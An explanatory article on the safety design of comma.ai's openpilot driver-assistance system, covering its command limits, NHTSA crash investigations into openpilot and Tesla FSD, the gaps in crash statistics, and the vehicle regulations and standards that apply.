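openpilot's commands must pass through a microcontroller called the panda, which runs its own safety code. It lets commands through only while the driver has cruise control switched on, and pressing the brake pedal always stops them. comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* adds that the car must not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react. For this the company follows two international standards, ISO 11270 for lane keeping and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control. It translates the steering limit into 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move the car 1 m sideways. If the lateral acceleration is constant, this gives

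$$1=\tfrac12\,a_{\text{lat}}\times0.9^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a_{\text{lat}}\approx2.5\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

Other limits depend on the make of car. One version of openpilot's control code for Toyotas has these values:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | 2.0 m/s² allowed, 1.5 m/s² used |
| Braking | 3.5 m/s² |
| Change in lateral acceleration at 75 mph, steering further into a bend | about 2.0 m/s³ |
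| The same, steering back towards straight | about 3.5 m/s³ |

The last two rows apply to Toyotas that accept a steering angle as the command.

In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai explains that the system's functional safety doesn't depend on the neural network, so users can change the network without weakening the safety limits. The checks are also easy to test, since they only compare a number with a threshold. comma.ai adds faults to the safety code on purpose to see whether its tests catch them, and a complete round takes 30 seconds. Verifying even a small network in a loop with a vehicle model is much harder.

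However, the limits apply to commands, not to the car's position on the road. A 1.8 m wide car centred in a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm to spare on each side. With a sideways acceleration of 2.5 m/s², it would cross the lane line in about 0.8 seconds without exceeding the steering limit. Unlike the predictive safety filters in research, this code doesn't check whether the car can stay on the road or stop in time.

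The braking limit can conflict with avoiding a collision. At 30 m/s, a car braking at 3.5 m/s² needs 129 m to stop, while one braking at 8 m/s² needs 56 m. If a stopped car is 100 m ahead, the car braking at 3.5 m/s² hits it at about 14 m/s. comma.ai accepts this because it expects the driver to step in. It writes in its account of the safety model that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option", which is true only if the driver notices the danger in time.

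### Crashes into stopped cars

On September 21, 2026, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into openpilot and about 30,000 of comma.ai's devices. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that cars with these devices had hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. The five crashes killed three people, and four of the crashes injured a total of 11. NHTSA confirmed that the system was on or engaged in several of the crashes, and its early review suggests that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead.

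In Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 struck an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), the Toyota's device was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by a third party.

The public evidence doesn't support blaming the crashes on the removal of MPC. Depending on the car and the settings, the learned policy, the hand-designed rule of Chill mode or the factory cruise control could have been choosing the speed. 汽车商业评论 also points out that a device can be switched on without controlling the car. Until investigators establish what was in control before each crash, nobody can count the crashes as failures of learned control.

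Perception is another possible cause. When comma.ai trained its network to detect the car ahead, its filtering discarded 78% of the low-speed frames. Version 0.10 reduced this to 52%. The company tested the change on recorded drives and in 25 simulated approaches to a stopped car. Twenty-five approaches are too few to reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand. If the system misses the stopped car, an MPC controller with a hard limit on distance will also plan to drive through it.

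IT之家 notes that older driver-assistance systems have long had the same trouble with stationary vehicles, and that Tesla and Ford have faced similar investigations.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla gives less detail about its software. In its early 2024 release notes for FSD version 12, it describes a single end-to-end neural network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. "End-to-end" here means that one network handles everything from camera images to driving decisions. Tesla doesn't specify in the notes whether the network outputs pedal and steering commands or a trajectory for a conventional controller to track.

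In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, including running red lights and driving against traffic. The investigation covers about 2.9 million cars. The opening document lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. Complaints to the agency were the source for 44 of the incidents, and the rest came from crash reports and the media.

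Accurate tracking and limits on steering and acceleration don't prevent a red-light violation if the plan goes through the light. The incident counts don't show whether the system failed to detect the light or detected it and still planned to go.

NHTSA opened another investigation, into FSD's performance in reduced visibility, in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. The opening document from NHTSA (2026) lists one death and one injury. The agency is examining whether FSD detects when visibility has become too poor for it and warns the driver in time. This investigation also concerns perception and driver warnings more than control.

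### What the crash counts leave out

Calculating a failure rate from these counts would require the distance each system drove and a complete list of its crashes. comma.ai advertises about 415 million miles, which works out to one crash per 83 million miles for the five crashes. That figure means very little because the advertised total doesn't show how much of the driving openpilot did. In logs from release 0.8.12, openpilot was engaged for only 26% of the recorded hours on one generation of devices.

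The list of crashes is probably incomplete too. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other a month later, when federal crash investigators contacted the company. A manufacturer that collects more data may therefore report more crashes and look less safe than one that collects less.

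Crash counts also leave out violations that a driver corrected. If openpilot drifts towards the lane edge and the driver steers back, no crash report records it, even though the controller would have broken the limit. A poor controller with attentive drivers can therefore look safer in the statistics than a better controller with distracted drivers.

The best available comparison would be between versions of openpilot on the same cars, before and after comma.ai removed MPC. It would keep the vehicles and many of the drivers the same, but it wouldn't isolate the controller, because perception and training changed at the same time. According to the release notes for version 0.11, users of the development version had come to prefer Experimental mode to the hand-designed speed control. The notes don't include how often each mode came too close to another car or needed the driver to intervene.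 Drivers may prefer the mode that feels more natural, whether or not it is safer.

### What the rules require

Vehicle regulations mostly specify how a car must behave, so the same limits apply to learned controllers and optimisers. According to Criticality Metrics' *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)*, UN Regulation 79 sets a steering limit of 0.5 g per second, or about 4.9 m/s³, on changes in lateral acceleration.

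UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, also has requirements for avoiding collisions. In its original version, if a slower car cuts in after being visible for long enough, the system must avoid a collision whenever

$$\text{time to collision}>\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times6}+0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed in metres per second. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the system must cope with any cut-in that leaves more than about 1.2 seconds. This is a limit on the outcome, much closer to a state-wise constraint than openpilot's limits on commands. The formula assumes braking at up to 6 m/s², well above the 3.5 m/s² in openpilot's Toyota code, because a Regulation 157 system can't rely on the driver to watch the road.

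The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes bills introduced in the US Congress to adapt federal vehicle safety standards to automated driving. NHTSA can also investigate defects in cars already on the road, and there too it judges the cars' behaviour. In its investigation of Avride, a driverless-car developer, NHTSA wrote that crashes may indicate "insufficient competence" in certain driving manoeuvres. The same criticism could apply to a badly tuned MPC controller.

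Safety standards distinguish somewhat between learned and hand-designed controllers. ISO 26262, which comma.ai says it observes, covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as when a camera system misses a stopped car in glare. Both standards apply to either kind of controller. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including how to choose and check training data and how to monitor the component after release. An MPC controller with a fixed physical model falls outside this standard, but if its vehicle model includes a neural network, that network would need the same scrutiny as other AI components.

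These standards mainly prescribe how to develop a system and gather evidence that it is safe. They don't set an acceptable probability of leaving the lane, or the weight a controller should give to tracking error. ISO's 2026 standard *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems* covers steering that needs no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. It excludes automated steering and sets requirements only for manual driving with the driver holding the wheel.
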